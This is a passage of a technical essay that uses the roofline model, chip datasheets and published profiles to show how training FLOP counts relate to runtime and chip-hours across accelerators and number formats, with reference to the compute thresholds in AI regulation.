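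*How To Scale Your Model* derives an intensity of about a × b / (a + b) FLOP per byte for a result tile with a rows and b columns in a 16-bit format. For a 128 × 128 tile, that is only 64 FLOP per byte. If every load had to come from main memory, the H100 could not exceed 214 TFLOP/s, and the multiplication would take 5.1 milliseconds rather than 1.11. Real programs are faster because the chip's processors work on neighbouring tiles at the same time and share many of the loads through the cache.

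The model can take this into account by giving every level of memory its own sloping line. Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025), in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, write the limit as:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak, bandwidth₁ × intensity₁, bandwidth₂ × intensity₂, …)

When the roofline model covers several levels of memory, each level has its own intensity, which is the number of operations per byte that crosses that level. In the plotted example, the memory closest to the arithmetic units is 16 times as fast as the memory outside the chip, but 256 times as many bytes pass through it, so it is the bottleneck. An analyst who looked only at the datasheet's memory bandwidth would overestimate the chip's attainable speed.

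A roofline based on main memory can also underestimate how fast a program runs. A matrix of width 4,096 takes up 34 megabytes in a 16-bit format and could stay in the H100's 50-megabyte cache. If a program multiplied it by one vector after another, the chip might not have to read the matrix from main memory each time. The correct sloping line would then be the one for the cache, which Williams and colleagues recommend using when all the data fit into a cache.

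### The network between chips

Large training runs use thousands of chips, which have to exchange results. *How To Scale Your Model* treats the connection between them as one more memory level, with its own bandwidth and operations per byte. The connection is usually much slower than main memory, so the chips must do many more operations per byte sent over it to avoid waiting for data.

The textbook's example divides one multiplication between two chips. Each chip gets half the columns of the first matrix and the matching half of the rows of the second. It multiplies them to get a full-sized matrix of partial sums, which the chips then send each other and add up. For square matrices of width n, each chip does n³ operations and sends 2n² bytes, or n/2 operations per byte sent. With the example's TPU and a link that carries 45 gigabytes per second in each direction, the chips are compute-bound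 only if the width is more than 8,755.

The H100 has a connection called NVLink to the other chips in its server, with 900 gigabytes per second in total or 450 in each direction. Connections between servers are slower. A network adapter with 400 gigabits per second, the speed that Nvidia's architecture paper gives for its own adapter, carries 50 gigabytes per second. The ridge points for these two links are about 2,200 and 19,800 FLOP per byte. For the 8,192-wide matrices, the textbook's method of splitting the work gives these limits:

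| Set-up | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Exchange (milliseconds) | Shortest runtime (milliseconds) | Chip time (chips × runtime) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1.11 | none | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Two H100s, NVLink | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Two H100s, 400-gigabit network | 0.56 | 2.68 | 2.68 | 5.37 |

The second chip halves the runtime over NVLink. Over the slower network, two chips take more than twice as long as one, so they use almost five times the chip time for the same operations. A competent developer would not split this multiplication between servers in this way, but every way of splitting the work has its own ratio of operations to bytes.

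Training runs commonly give each chip (or group of chips) a full copy of the model and different training texts. After each step, the chips add up their gradients, which are the proposed changes to the parameters. With 16-bit gradients, each chip sends about four bytes per parameter, two to compute the sum and two to distribute it. Each chip also does six operations per parameter for each of its tokens. With the 16,000 tokens per chip from the textbook's batch, each chip does about 24,600 FLOP per byte sent, which is above the ridge point of 19,800 for the 400-gigabit link.

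Suppose the developer uses 256 chips for the same batch instead of 128. Each chip processes half as many tokens but has to send as many bytes as before, so the intensity falls to 12,300 and the network becomes the bottleneck. At best, each step takes 20 percent less time rather than 50 percent less, and the run needs 61 percent more chip-hours. The operation total stays the same, so a developer who wants to finish sooner can use more chip-hours to train the same model.

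### Why real programs run below the roof

The roofline gives a lower limit on runtime, and it rests on assumptions that are never quite true, such as that arithmetic and data movement overlap perfectly. *How To Scale Your Model* points out that if they do not overlap at all, the runtime is the sum of the two times rather than the longer one, so this assumption can make the limit too low by at most a factor of two. The error depends on the intensity. Without overlap, the multiplication of two full matrices would take 11 percent longer and the multiplication by a vector less than 1 percent longer. The runtime would double only near the ridge point, where both times are about equal.

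Verhelst and colleagues note that the sharp corner of the graph becomes a curve when data transfer and calculation only partly overlap. Their energy graph is curved regardless of overlap, because moving data uses electricity even when it adds no time. Nvidia built the H100 to copy data in the background while it calculates, so good software can come close to full overlap.

The calculation also assumes that the chip reaches its datasheet peak. *How To Scale Your Model* reports that H100s and their successors, the B200s, usually reach only 80 to 85 percent of it, while TPUs can get close to 95 percent. At 80 to 85 percent of peak, the H100 needs 1.3 to 1.4 milliseconds to multiply the two full matrices. The peak also applies only to the units that multiply matrices. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic outside these units, Nvidia lists 67 TFLOP/s, about a fifteenth of the 16-bit peak, so work that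 cannot use the matrix units has a much lower roof.

The roofline model leaves out the time it takes to start a task. *The Configuration Wall* (Van Delm, Crols and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary accelerator that processes 100 elements per clock cycle but needs three cycles of preparation before each launch. If each launch contains one cycle of work, the average speed is only 25 elements per cycle. With 300 cycles of work per launch, it is 99. A program with many tiny tasks can therefore be slow even if its operational intensity is high.

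Work also does not always divide evenly among a chip's processors. The H100 has 132, each of which calculates one tile of the result at a time. With 128 × 128 tiles, the 8,192-wide result has 4,096 tiles. The processors finish 4,092 of them in 31 rounds and need another round for the last four, which adds 3 percent to the runtime. A matrix of width 1,536 has 144 tiles. The chip does 132 in the first round and 12 in the second, so it takes 83 percent longer than it would if the work divided evenly. Programmers can reduce this loss by choosing a different tile size, but it is generally a larger share of the runtime for small operations than for large ones.

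The quality of the software can matter more than any of these effects. For one of the AMD processors, Williams and colleagues drew limits below the peak, called ceilings, for programs that lack certain optimisations. The peak was 17.6 billion FLOP/s, but a program that mixed additions and multiplications unevenly could reach only 8.8 billion. If it also failed to use the processor's parallel instructions, the ceiling was 2.2 billion. The same operations on the same chip could therefore take very different amounts of time, depending on how the program was written.

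*KernelSight-LM* (Yao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) predicted the runtimes of individual operations in trained language models on a type of modern GPU for which its method had no measurements. The roofline baseline was off by 22 percent. A correction factor learned from other GPUs reduced the error to 12.1 percent, and short tests on the target GPU reduced it to 3.8 percent. An error of 22 percent is small next to the factor of 295 between the two multiplications above, so the roofline captures the largest differences. But these runtimes are for single chips, and a training run also has delays that affect the whole cluster.

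### From one operation to a whole run

A training run consists of many operations with different intensities. If a chip does them one after another, the shortest possible runtime is the sum of their minimum times, so a small share of the operations can take up most of the run. A run of 10^25 FLOP on the 20,000 H100s from the earlier example would take 5.9 days if all the operations were compute-bound and the chips reached their full peak. If 1 percent of the operations had an intensity of 1, they would take 295 times as long as they otherwise would, and the run would last 23 days. Those operations would take up three quarters of that time, and utilisation would be about 25 percent. If only 0.1 percent of the operations had that intensity, the run would take 7.6 days.

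The runtime also depends on the chip. On a chip with the same peak throughput and twice the memory bandwidth, the same run with 1 percent of low-intensity operations would take 14 days instead of 23. Determining the runtime from a FLOP total therefore also requires the intensity of the work and the chip's ratio of peak throughput to memory bandwidth, and compute thresholds specify neither. An inspector who knows only the total and the chips can calculate only the minimum runtime from the roofline, which is the operation count divided by peak throughput, here 5.9 days.

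Reporting total bytes alongside total operations would improve the runtime estimate, but it could still be too low. In the example with 1 percent of low-intensity operations, if the other 99 percent have the intensity of the two full matrices, the whole run averages about 97 FLOP per byte. With this average, the roofline formula gives a minimum of 18 days, which is still five days too short. Using the average assumes that the chips can fetch data for the low-intensity operations while calculating the others, which they can't do if the operations have to wait for each other's results.

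## Do measured runtimes follow operation counts inside a model?

In the last example, 1 percent of a run's operations took three quarters of the time. Engineers can test how closely real models match this by profiling them, which means recording how long each step takes on the chip. Real models show a milder version of the effect. In an early profile of a transformer, 0.2 percent of the operations took 39 percent of the time.

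### Small operations that take a lot of time

A transformer layer does nearly all its arithmetic in matrix products, with smaller steps in between. Normalisation rescales a token's list of numbers to keep them in a convenient range. Softmax turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. Element-wise steps change each number separately, for example by setting negative values to zero. These smaller steps do only a few operations on each number they fetch, so they are memory-bound.

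Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, recorded operations and runtime side by side for one layer of BERT-large, a language model from 2018 with a width of 1,024. They ran the forward and backward passes on Nvidia's V100, which is two generations older than the H100, with eight texts of 512 tokens and mostly 16-bit numbers. With PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, the steps took 8.1 milliseconds in total. The last column follows from their figures:

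| Type of step | Share of operations | Share of runtime | Microseconds per billion operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 99.80% | 61.0% | 15 |
| Normalisation, including softmax | 0.17% | 25.5% | 3,600 |
| Element-wise steps | 0.03% | 13.5% | 10,400 |

The slowest step was the softmax in the backward pass, which took 790 microseconds for 0.17 billion operations. The largest matrix products each did about 200 times as many operations but took about 450 microseconds. The step that sets negative values to zero took 112 microseconds, though the paper lists no operations for it. The matrix product that calculates attention scores took more than three times as long per operation as the largest ones, because it works on small matrices.

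The JRC study cites this paper to justify leaving the small steps out of an operation count. That is reasonable, since the error is 0.2 percent and the Commission allows 30 percent. But the same table also lists runtime shares, which matter for the JRC's other method, the hardware-based estimate. Erben and colleagues note that this method includes the small steps by default. It includes them through their runtime, which can distort the result. The matrix products in the BERT layer ran at 54 percent of the V100's peak. A developer who assumed that utilisation for the full 8.1 milliseconds would calculate about 550 billion operations, when the layer needs only 336 billion. The correct utilisation is the average over all the steps, about 33 percent.

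Small steps also occupy a chip with work other than floating-point arithmetic. *Performance Analysis and Optimization of 3D Generative Diffusion Models across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that over 70 percent of the instructions in the main matrix program on an H100 were floating-point. Element-wise programs contained relatively few floating-point instructions and relied heavily on integer arithmetic and data movement. The American laws also count integer operations, so a literal reading might include some of this work, which the 6PD estimate ignores.

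How long the small steps take depends partly on the software. PyTorch ran many of them as separate programs, each reading its numbers from main memory and writing the results back. Ivanov and colleagues merged neighbouring steps (a technique called fusion) so that the numbers could stay on the chip, and they chose better data layouts in memory. These changes cut data movement by about 23 percent and made the layer 1.3 times as fast. The training mathematics stayed the same, so the 6PD total did too. The small steps still took about 35 percent of the time.

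### More operations in less time

Fusion saved time in the BERT layer without adding arithmetic. FlashAttention, a program for calculating attention, does extra arithmetic to save time.

For a text of N tokens, each attention head produces an N × N table of scores. The standard method writes this table to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads them again for the next matrix product. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) measured attention for GPT-2 medium on an A100, with 64 texts of 1,024 tokens and 16 heads. With 16-bit numbers, one copy of all the tables takes 2.1 gigabytes, far more than the chip's small, fast memories can hold.

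FlashAttention works on one tile of the table at a time and never writes the whole table to main memory. The difficulty is that softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in its row, and a tile contains only part of the row. The program therefore keeps two numbers for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum of the exponentials so far, ℓ, which it calculates relative to m to avoid very large numbers. When it adds a tile with its own maximum and sum, it updates the total:

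ℓ(new) = e^(m − m(new)) × ℓ + e^(m(tile) − m(new)) × ℓ(tile)

It rescales the partial output in the same way. After the last tile, the result is the same as with the standard method, apart from rounding. The backward pass needs the table again, so the chip recalculates it tile by tile from the original inputs, which adds operations. Dao and colleagues report these figures for the forward and backward passes together:

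| | Standard attention | FlashAttention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 | +13% |
| Main memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 | −89% |
| Runtime (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 | −82% |

Memory traffic explains most of the difference in runtime. The A100's bandwidth is 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second, depending on the version, so moving 40.3 gigabytes takes at least 20 to 27 milliseconds, while moving 4.4 gigabytes takes at least 2 to 3 milliseconds.

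The operation counts look too low for a batch of 64 texts, since the two matrix products in the forward pass alone should take about 275 billion operations at these dimensions. The relative increase is about right, though, because attention needs six matrix products across the forward and backward passes, and repeating one adds 17 percent.

Full recomputation made a training step more than a third longer in Korthikanti and colleagues' tests. In Dao and colleagues' method, recomputation shortens the step because recalculating the table on the chip is faster than fetching it from main memory. They trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as with existing software, although the model's operation count under the Commission's rules would be the same.

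A method can also use fewer operations without running faster. Before FlashAttention, researchers developed many approximate versions of attention that skip some comparisons between tokens. These need far fewer operations for long texts, but Dao and colleagues point out that many were no faster in practice.

### Ranking models by operations or by speed

Differences between steps can make whole models with similar operation counts run at different speeds. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared image-recognition models using speeds measured on a V100. EfficientNets, which were found by an automated search for designs with few operations, were among the most accurate models for a given operation count, but they ran more slowly than two other families, RegNets and Swin Transformers, at similar counts. Swin Transformers were the most accurate at a given speed.

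A model's depth can have a similar effect. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer image model with a wider one that had fewer layers and used about the same number of operations. The deep model looked clearly better for its operation count, but this advantage largely disappeared when they compared the models by speed instead. A chip has to finish one layer before it starts the next, but it can work on many parts of a wide layer at once.

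Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, modified ResNet-50 and timed the forward pass for 128 images on an A100. When they replaced each large matrix with a product of two thinner ones, the model needed far fewer operations but took longer, because the additional products caused more memory traffic and more program launches. When they removed a normalisation step, the operation count hardly changed but the model became much faster. They did not keep accuracy constant, so the experiment shows how design changes affect runtime but not which design is better.

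The total size of all inputs and outputs, a rough measure of memory traffic, correctly ranked the ResNet-50 variants by runtime. But Bartoldson and colleagues considered it too inaccurate to replace measuring runtime.

Language models with the same operation count can also differ in speed. Anthony, Hatef and colleagues (2024) found in *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* that a common design with 2.7 billion parameters trains almost 20 percent faster after small changes to its shape. One of the shapes they tested divides a width of 2,560 among 40 attention heads, making each head 64 numbers wide, which suits the A100's matrix units. The formula for the operation count doesn't include the number of heads, so changing it affects the runtime but not the total used for legal thresholds.

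Operation counts predict runtime much better within a family of similar models. Dehghani and colleagues give speeds on Google's TPUs for four versions of ViT-Base, an image model, that differ mainly in how finely they divide each image. The operations per image range from 0.93 billion to 78.5 billion, a factor of 84, and the time per image rises from 0.11 to 7.17 milliseconds, a factor of 65. The time per operation varies by a factor of only 1.6, so anyone who knew the speed of one version could have predicted the others fairly well from their operation counts.

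### Why width helps

The models that come near the legal thresholds are also all very wide. Doubling the width of a standard transformer layer quadruples the number of parameters and the work in the large matrix products that use them, but only doubles the work of the comparisons between tokens and the small steps. The work of softmax also only doubles, as long as the wider model has more heads rather than wider ones.

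Applying this to the BERT layer roughly shows how the shares change. The table assumes that each kind of step still runs at the speed per operation that Ivanov and colleagues measured on the V100.

| Width | Matrix products, share of runtime | Small steps, share of runtime |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (measured) | 61% | 39% |
| 4,096 (extrapolated) | 84% | 16% |
| 12,288, as in GPT-3 (extrapolated) | 94% | 6% |

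Anthony and colleagues also timed single layers and found that matrix products took up 68.3 percent of the runtime in medium-sized models and 94.9 percent in large ones.

Large matrix products also have a more predictable speed. In tests on an A100, Bartoldson and colleagues found that runtime rose linearly with the number of operations for square matrices about 4,096 or more wide. For small matrices, the two could be unrelated, and some products took longer than others that needed more operations. A wide model therefore spends most of its training time on work whose runtime tracks the operation count well. If the small steps take 6 percent of the time, doubling the time they take makes the run only 6 percent longer.

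Developers lose some of this advantage when they divide each layer among several chips. With eight chips, each does an eighth of the matrix work, but *RPEG* (2026), which models the cost of training, assumes that normalisation and some other small steps do not shrink in proportion. These steps then take up a larger share of the runtime again, unless the developer divides them among the chips as well.

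### Fused operations and newer chips

Since 2022, fusion has become standard in training software. Nvidia's Megatron Core, for example, now fuses some of the steps that send tokens to different experts, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). But chips have become much faster at multiplying matrices, so the remaining steps take up a larger share of the runtime.

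*Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) profiled the training of Llama 3 8B, a model of width 4,096, on eight AMD MI300X chips. Matrix products took about 60 percent of the time in the forward and backward passes. This is similar to the BERT figure from five years earlier, but the two aren't directly comparable because *Chopper* counted attention separately, including its matrix products. It did so because the version of FlashAttention it used fuses those products with the softmax. The run also used no automatic fusion for the other steps, so a well-optimised run would probably spend less time on them.

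In one test by Kurzynski and colleagues, the backward pass of attention took less time with two texts per chip than with one, although it used the same method and had to do twice as many operations. They concluded that the software was poorly optimised for single texts. For training as a whole, the biggest gap between theoretical and actual speed came from the chips lowering their clock rate, which slows every operation.

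Small steps also take up time in models without attention. *Characterizing the Behavior of Training Mamba-based State Space Models on GPUs* (2025) profiled models that keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing all the tokens. Matrix products took up to 60 percent of the training time, and steps such as normalisation took up to 30 percent.

*Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) reports runtimes for GPT-2 on a recent Nvidia workstation chip. Processing four short texts with 32-bit numbers took 7.3 milliseconds, including 6.4 for matrix products. After a switch to 16-bit numbers and some other optimisations, the matrix products took 2.7 milliseconds, but the total fell only to 4.2, partly because the chip now had to convert numbers between the two formats. The matrix products' share of the runtime dropped from 88 to 65 percent.

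In attention, the exponential function in the softmax is often the bottleneck on new chips. If each head is 128 numbers wide, every score requires 512 operations in matrix products and one exponential, which adds only 0.2 percent to the operation count. Each of the H100's processors can do 4,096 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials, according to *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026). For a tile of 128 × 128 scores, the matrix products take 2,048 cycles and the exponentials 1,024. The newer GB200 is twice as fast at matrix products but no faster at exponentials, so each takes 1,024 cycles.

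Good software avoids much of this delay by calculating the exponentials for one tile while the matrix units work on another. On the H100, the exponentials then need not add any time. On the GB200, they already take as long as the matrix products, so if the developer switches to 8-bit numbers, which halves the time for the matrix products, the exponentials determine the speed.

FlashAttention-4, a 2026 version for this generation of chips, gets around the problem by doing more arithmetic. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) describes how it calculates some of the exponentials with a third-degree polynomial on units that would otherwise be partly idle. Such a polynomial takes at least six additions and multiplications, so the operation count rises while the runtime falls.

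Whether the extra operations save time depends on the chip. Nvidia's B300 calculates exponentials twice as fast as the B200, the chip in the GB200. *FLAMIA* (2026) presents an attention program for both chips. The program uses the polynomial on the B200 but not for one 8-bit configuration on the B300, where the extra operations only slow the program down.

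## Do the same operations cost the same on different chips and in different number formats?

A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 22 million chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, if it uses 16-bit numbers and reaches 40 percent of peak throughput. On Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator, the same number of operations would take about 200,000 chip-hours with 4-bit numbers and the same utilisation, but the total counted toward a legal threshold would not change. The faster hardware cuts chip-hours by a factor of 13, and the narrower number format cuts them by a further factor of 9.

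### Peaks and ridge points

The table below lists peak throughput without sparsity for nine accelerators. Most of the figures come from the manufacturers, but those for the A100, Google's Ironwood (a TPU) and Amazon's Trainium2 come from Patel and Singh. Nvidia gives bandwidth for the B200 and B300 in servers of eight chips, so the table uses an eighth of each server's total, which is 64 terabytes per second for the B200 server (*DGX B200 Datasheet*, 2026) and 62 for the B300 server (Nvidia's datasheet for that server). Nvidia calls its figures for Rubin preliminary. The MI300X's throughput and bandwidth come from two AMD datasheets, and the MI355X's figures come from AMD's product page. A dash means that the sources give no floating-point peak for that format.

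| Chip | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit peak | 4-bit peak | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point, 16-bit (FLOP per byte) | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | – | – | 2.0 | 156 | – | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 3.35 | 295 | 591 | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 8.0 | 281 | 563 | 1,125 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 7.75 | 290 | 581 | 1,742 |
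| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 22 | 182 | 795 | 1,591 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 2,615 | – | 5.3 | 247 | 493 | – |
| AMD MI355X | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,100 | 8.0 | 313 | 625 | 1,263 |
| Google Ironwood | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 7.37 | 313 | 626 | – |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | – | 2.9 | 230 | 448 | – |

In the 16-bit format, Nvidia's ridge point almost doubled from the A100 to the H100, stayed about the same for the B200 and B300, and falls with Rubin, whose memory is much faster. If each chip uses its narrowest format instead, the ridge point rises from 156 on the A100 to 591 on the H100 and about 1,600 on Rubin.

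Yao and colleagues point out that a higher ridge point can turn compute-bound work into memory-bound work. For example, a 16-bit operation with an intensity of 200 FLOP per byte can run at the A100's full peak of 312 TFLOP/s. On the H100, memory bandwidth limits it to 670 TFLOP/s, or 68 percent of peak. The operation runs 2.1 times as fast on the H100 as on the A100, although the H100's peak is 3.2 times as high. On Rubin, it would be compute-bound again.

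The same applies to a whole run. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on A100s, with 70 hours of compute-bound work at peak arithmetic speed and 30 hours of memory-bound steps that involve almost no arithmetic. If a developer moves the job to the same number of newer chips, the first part speeds up in proportion to peak arithmetic speed and the second in proportion to memory bandwidth. The last row assumes that only the compute-bound part switches to 8-bit numbers.

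| Chip and format | Compute-bound hours | Memory-bound hours | Total hours | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| H100, 16-bit | 22.1 | 17.9 | 40.0 | 55% |
| B200, 16-bit | 9.7 | 7.5 | 17.2 | 56% |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 5.5 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 67% |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 31% |

A utilisation figure from one chip therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. Even chips with the same peak can differ. Patel and Singh note that Nvidia's H200 has the H100's arithmetic units but a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. The H200 would finish the job in 34.6 hours instead of 40.

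Article 51 of the AI Act tells the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect developments such as "increased hardware efficiency". In *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim, who later co-wrote the JRC study, called this wording somewhat misplaced. He argued that better hardware makes a given number of operations cheaper but doesn't change what a model trained with them can do. That is a good reason to keep the threshold fixed if it is meant to track capability, but reaching a fixed threshold takes less hardware with every chip generation.

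Heim lists proportional cost as an advantage of compute thresholds: training a model with 10^26 operations costs about ten times as much as training one with 10^25. This holds if both developers use the same chip and number format. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^25 operations take 7 million chip-hours on H100s in 16-bit, while 10^26 operations would take 2 million on Rubin chips in 4-bit. The run above the American threshold could therefore occupy fewer chips for less time than the run at the European one. Heim also expects falling costs to let less wealthy developers reach a fixed threshold.

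### Measured speed against the datasheet

A chip's peak speed on a datasheet is its number of compute units multiplied by its peak clock rate and by the operations each unit performs per cycle. AMD's MI355X has 256 compute units and a peak clock rate of 2.4 billion cycles per second, so its 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s implies about 4,096 operations per unit per cycle. If the chip lowers its clock to 1.8 billion cycles per second to stay within its power limit, even software that uses every cycle can reach only three-quarters of that peak.

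How close a chip comes to its peak speed varies by manufacturer. Patel and Singh cite an independent benchmark in which the MI300X reached about 620 TFLOP/s in 16-bit, or 47 percent of its 1,307 TFLOP/s peak. They put a well-tuned matrix multiplication on the H100 at 80 to 90 percent of peak, or roughly 790 to 890 TFLOP/s. At these speeds, a developer who switched from the H100 to the MI300X would need about 30 to 40 percent more chip-hours for its matrix multiplications, although the datasheets imply it would need 24 percent fewer.

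Patel and Singh blame AMD's less mature software, while Kurzynski and colleagues traced the largest loss on the same chip to its lower clock rate. Software improves, so an MI300X may need fewer chip-hours per operation over the years without any change in the hardware, but the power limit that lowers its clock rate is harder to remove.

Software written for one generation of chips can also be less efficient on the next. FlashAttention-2, an improved version of the attention program from the previous section, reaches 50 to 73 percent of peak on the A100 but only about 35 percent on the H100, according to figures in Patel and Singh's survey. That is 156 to 228 TFLOP/s on the A100 and 346 on the H100, so attention became 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast while the peak more than tripled. A later version, FlashAttention-3, uses the H100's ability to move data in the background.

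These tests cover single operations. MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whole systems by measuring how long each participant takes to train the same model on the same data to a fixed quality. In 2023, Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave completed a task based on GPT-3 in 10.9 minutes with 3,584 H100s. Later that year, Nvidia completed it in 3.9 minutes with 10,752. The second run used three times as many chips but only about 7 percent more chip-hours, although the software had also improved.

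Datasheet peaks also predicted the speedup between chip generations fairly well. Nvidia reported in November 2024 that the B200 was about twice as fast per chip as the H100 on the GPT-3 task. The ratio of their peaks is 2.3, so the B200 used a slightly smaller share of its peak. Nvidia tunes its software carefully for the benchmark, and an ordinary developer may see a larger gap.

MLPerf fixes the quality a model must reach rather than the number of operations. Participants with many chips tend to use larger batches, and a model trained with very large batches usually needs more tokens to reach the same quality. Two systems may therefore perform different numbers of operations to complete the same task, so the benchmark is a better guide to hardware use per trained model than per operation.

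### Fewer bits per number

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size and a fraction that sets its precision. BF16, a common 16-bit format for training, has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. A common 8-bit format has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. The 4-bit format of recent chips has two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. To represent very large or small numbers, the software divides the numbers into small blocks and stores a shared scale factor for each block.

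Narrower number formats save time in two ways. Circuits that multiply shorter fractions are much smaller, so more of them fit in the same chip area, and the chip moves fewer bytes. When a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on an H100, the ridge point (the operations per byte at which work becomes compute-bound) doubles, but so does the number of operations the chip does per byte moved. A wide matrix therefore still needs a batch of about 300 tokens to become compute-bound.

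Not every chip follows this pattern. On Rubin, going from 16 to 8 bits raises peak throughput by a factor of 4.4, because Nvidia put most of the added arithmetic capacity into the narrow formats. This increases the smallest compute-bound batch from about 180 tokens to about 400. On the B300, going from 8 to 4 bits triples peak throughput. AMD's MI355X processes 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones, while Nvidia's chips process 6-bit numbers at the same speed as 8-bit ones.

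Two formats with the same number of bits can differ even more in speed. The B200 performs 8-bit integer and 8-bit floating-point operations at the same rate, but the B300 is about 24 times slower with the integers, and Rubin is 70 times slower. Nvidia has nearly removed integer arithmetic from its matrix units because developers now prefer floating-point formats. Under the American laws, a run with 10^26 integer operations would have the same status as one with 10^26 floating-point operations, but the integer run could take 70 times as long on Rubin.

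Nvidia also lists a speed of 400 TFLOP/s for 32-bit matrix multiplication on Rubin, although the chip's 32-bit units reach only 130 TFLOP/s. The chip reaches the higher speed by emulation, assembling each 32-bit product from several products in narrower formats. A developer could count each 32-bit product as one operation or several, and the New York definition doesn't specify which.

Erben and colleagues defend counting operations equally regardless of number format. They write that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers and the same total number of operations, though training can take twice as long. A regulator interested in capability can therefore ignore the format, but someone who infers chip-hours from the total can be off by a factor of two.

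### How much of the speed-up training achieves

Halving the time for matrix products cuts the time for a whole run by less than half, because the other steps stay in wider formats. In the previous section's rough extrapolation for a model as wide as GPT-3, matrix products take 94 percent of the runtime. If they run twice as fast, the total falls to 53 percent of the original. At a width of 4,096, where they take 84 percent, it falls to 58 percent. A switch to 4-bit numbers that made matrix products four times as fast would reduce the total to 30 percent at GPT-3's width and 37 percent at 4,096.

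DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was the best-documented large model trained mostly in 8-bit at the time. According to its technical report, it has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The main stage of training took about 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or 54 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak throughput for these formats but slower links to other chips. The formula from the second section gives:

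6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the total from the formula by the chip-hours gives about 343 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 35 percent of the 16-bit peak or 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. Both percentages are correct, so a reader who sees only one needs to know which peak it refers to. A regulator who multiplied 35 percent by the 8-bit peak and the chip-hours would get 6.6 × 10^24 operations, twice the formula's total.

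The numerator can also vary. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 385 or 432 TFLOP/s per chip for the same model. Both figures include attention, which 6PD leaves out. The lower one includes only comparisons with earlier tokens, which are the ones the model needs, and the higher one includes the full table of scores. The paper divides both by the 16-bit peak to get utilisation of 39 and 44 percent. Published or easily calculated utilisation figures for this model thus range from 17 to 44 percent.

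For chips that run programs in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak throughput of the narrowest format. This is meant to err on the high side. If a regulator applied the rule to DeepSeek-V3 and assumed 40 percent utilisation, the estimate would be 7.6 × 10^24 operations, more than double the formula's result. At 60 percent, the top of the JRC study's range for language models, the estimate would be 1.1 × 10^25 and the model would appear to cross the EU threshold.

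DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the matrix products that involve parameters, and wider formats for attention, normalisation, the embeddings and the part that assigns tokens to experts. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of a 16-bit run's. The H800's matrix units add up 8-bit products with too little precision for long sums, so DeepSeek's software moves the partial sums to the chip's ordinary units after every 128 products, which takes extra instructions.

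DeepSeek also reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processors for exchanging data, because a mixture-of-experts model has to send tokens between experts on different chips. Meta reached about 400 TFLOP/s per H100 with Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token and was trained in 16-bit. So DeepSeek performed fewer counted operations per chip-hour than Meta, even though its number format has twice the peak speed. DeepSeek would probably have needed still more chip-hours in 16-bit, but nobody has published the same run in both formats.

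Training in 4-bit is newer. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, describes a model with 12 billion parameters that trained on 10 trillion tokens and came close to the accuracy of an 8-bit version. Nvidia kept roughly 15 percent of the large matrices in 16-bit because training became unstable otherwise. On a B200, 16-bit products take four times as long as 4-bit ones, so this 15 percent would take up about 41 percent of the matrix time. All the matrix products together would run about 1.4 times as fast as in 8-bit, rather than the twice as fast they would run if all were in 4-bit.

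An MLPerf result from November 2025 fits this estimate. With 4-bit numbers, 2,560 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation of the B200) completed a task based on Llama 3.1 405B 45 percent faster than 2,496 of them had in the previous round. That corresponds to about 30 percent fewer chip-hours, compared with the 50 percent the datasheet would suggest. Other software improvements may have contributed, so the format's share of the reduction could be smaller.

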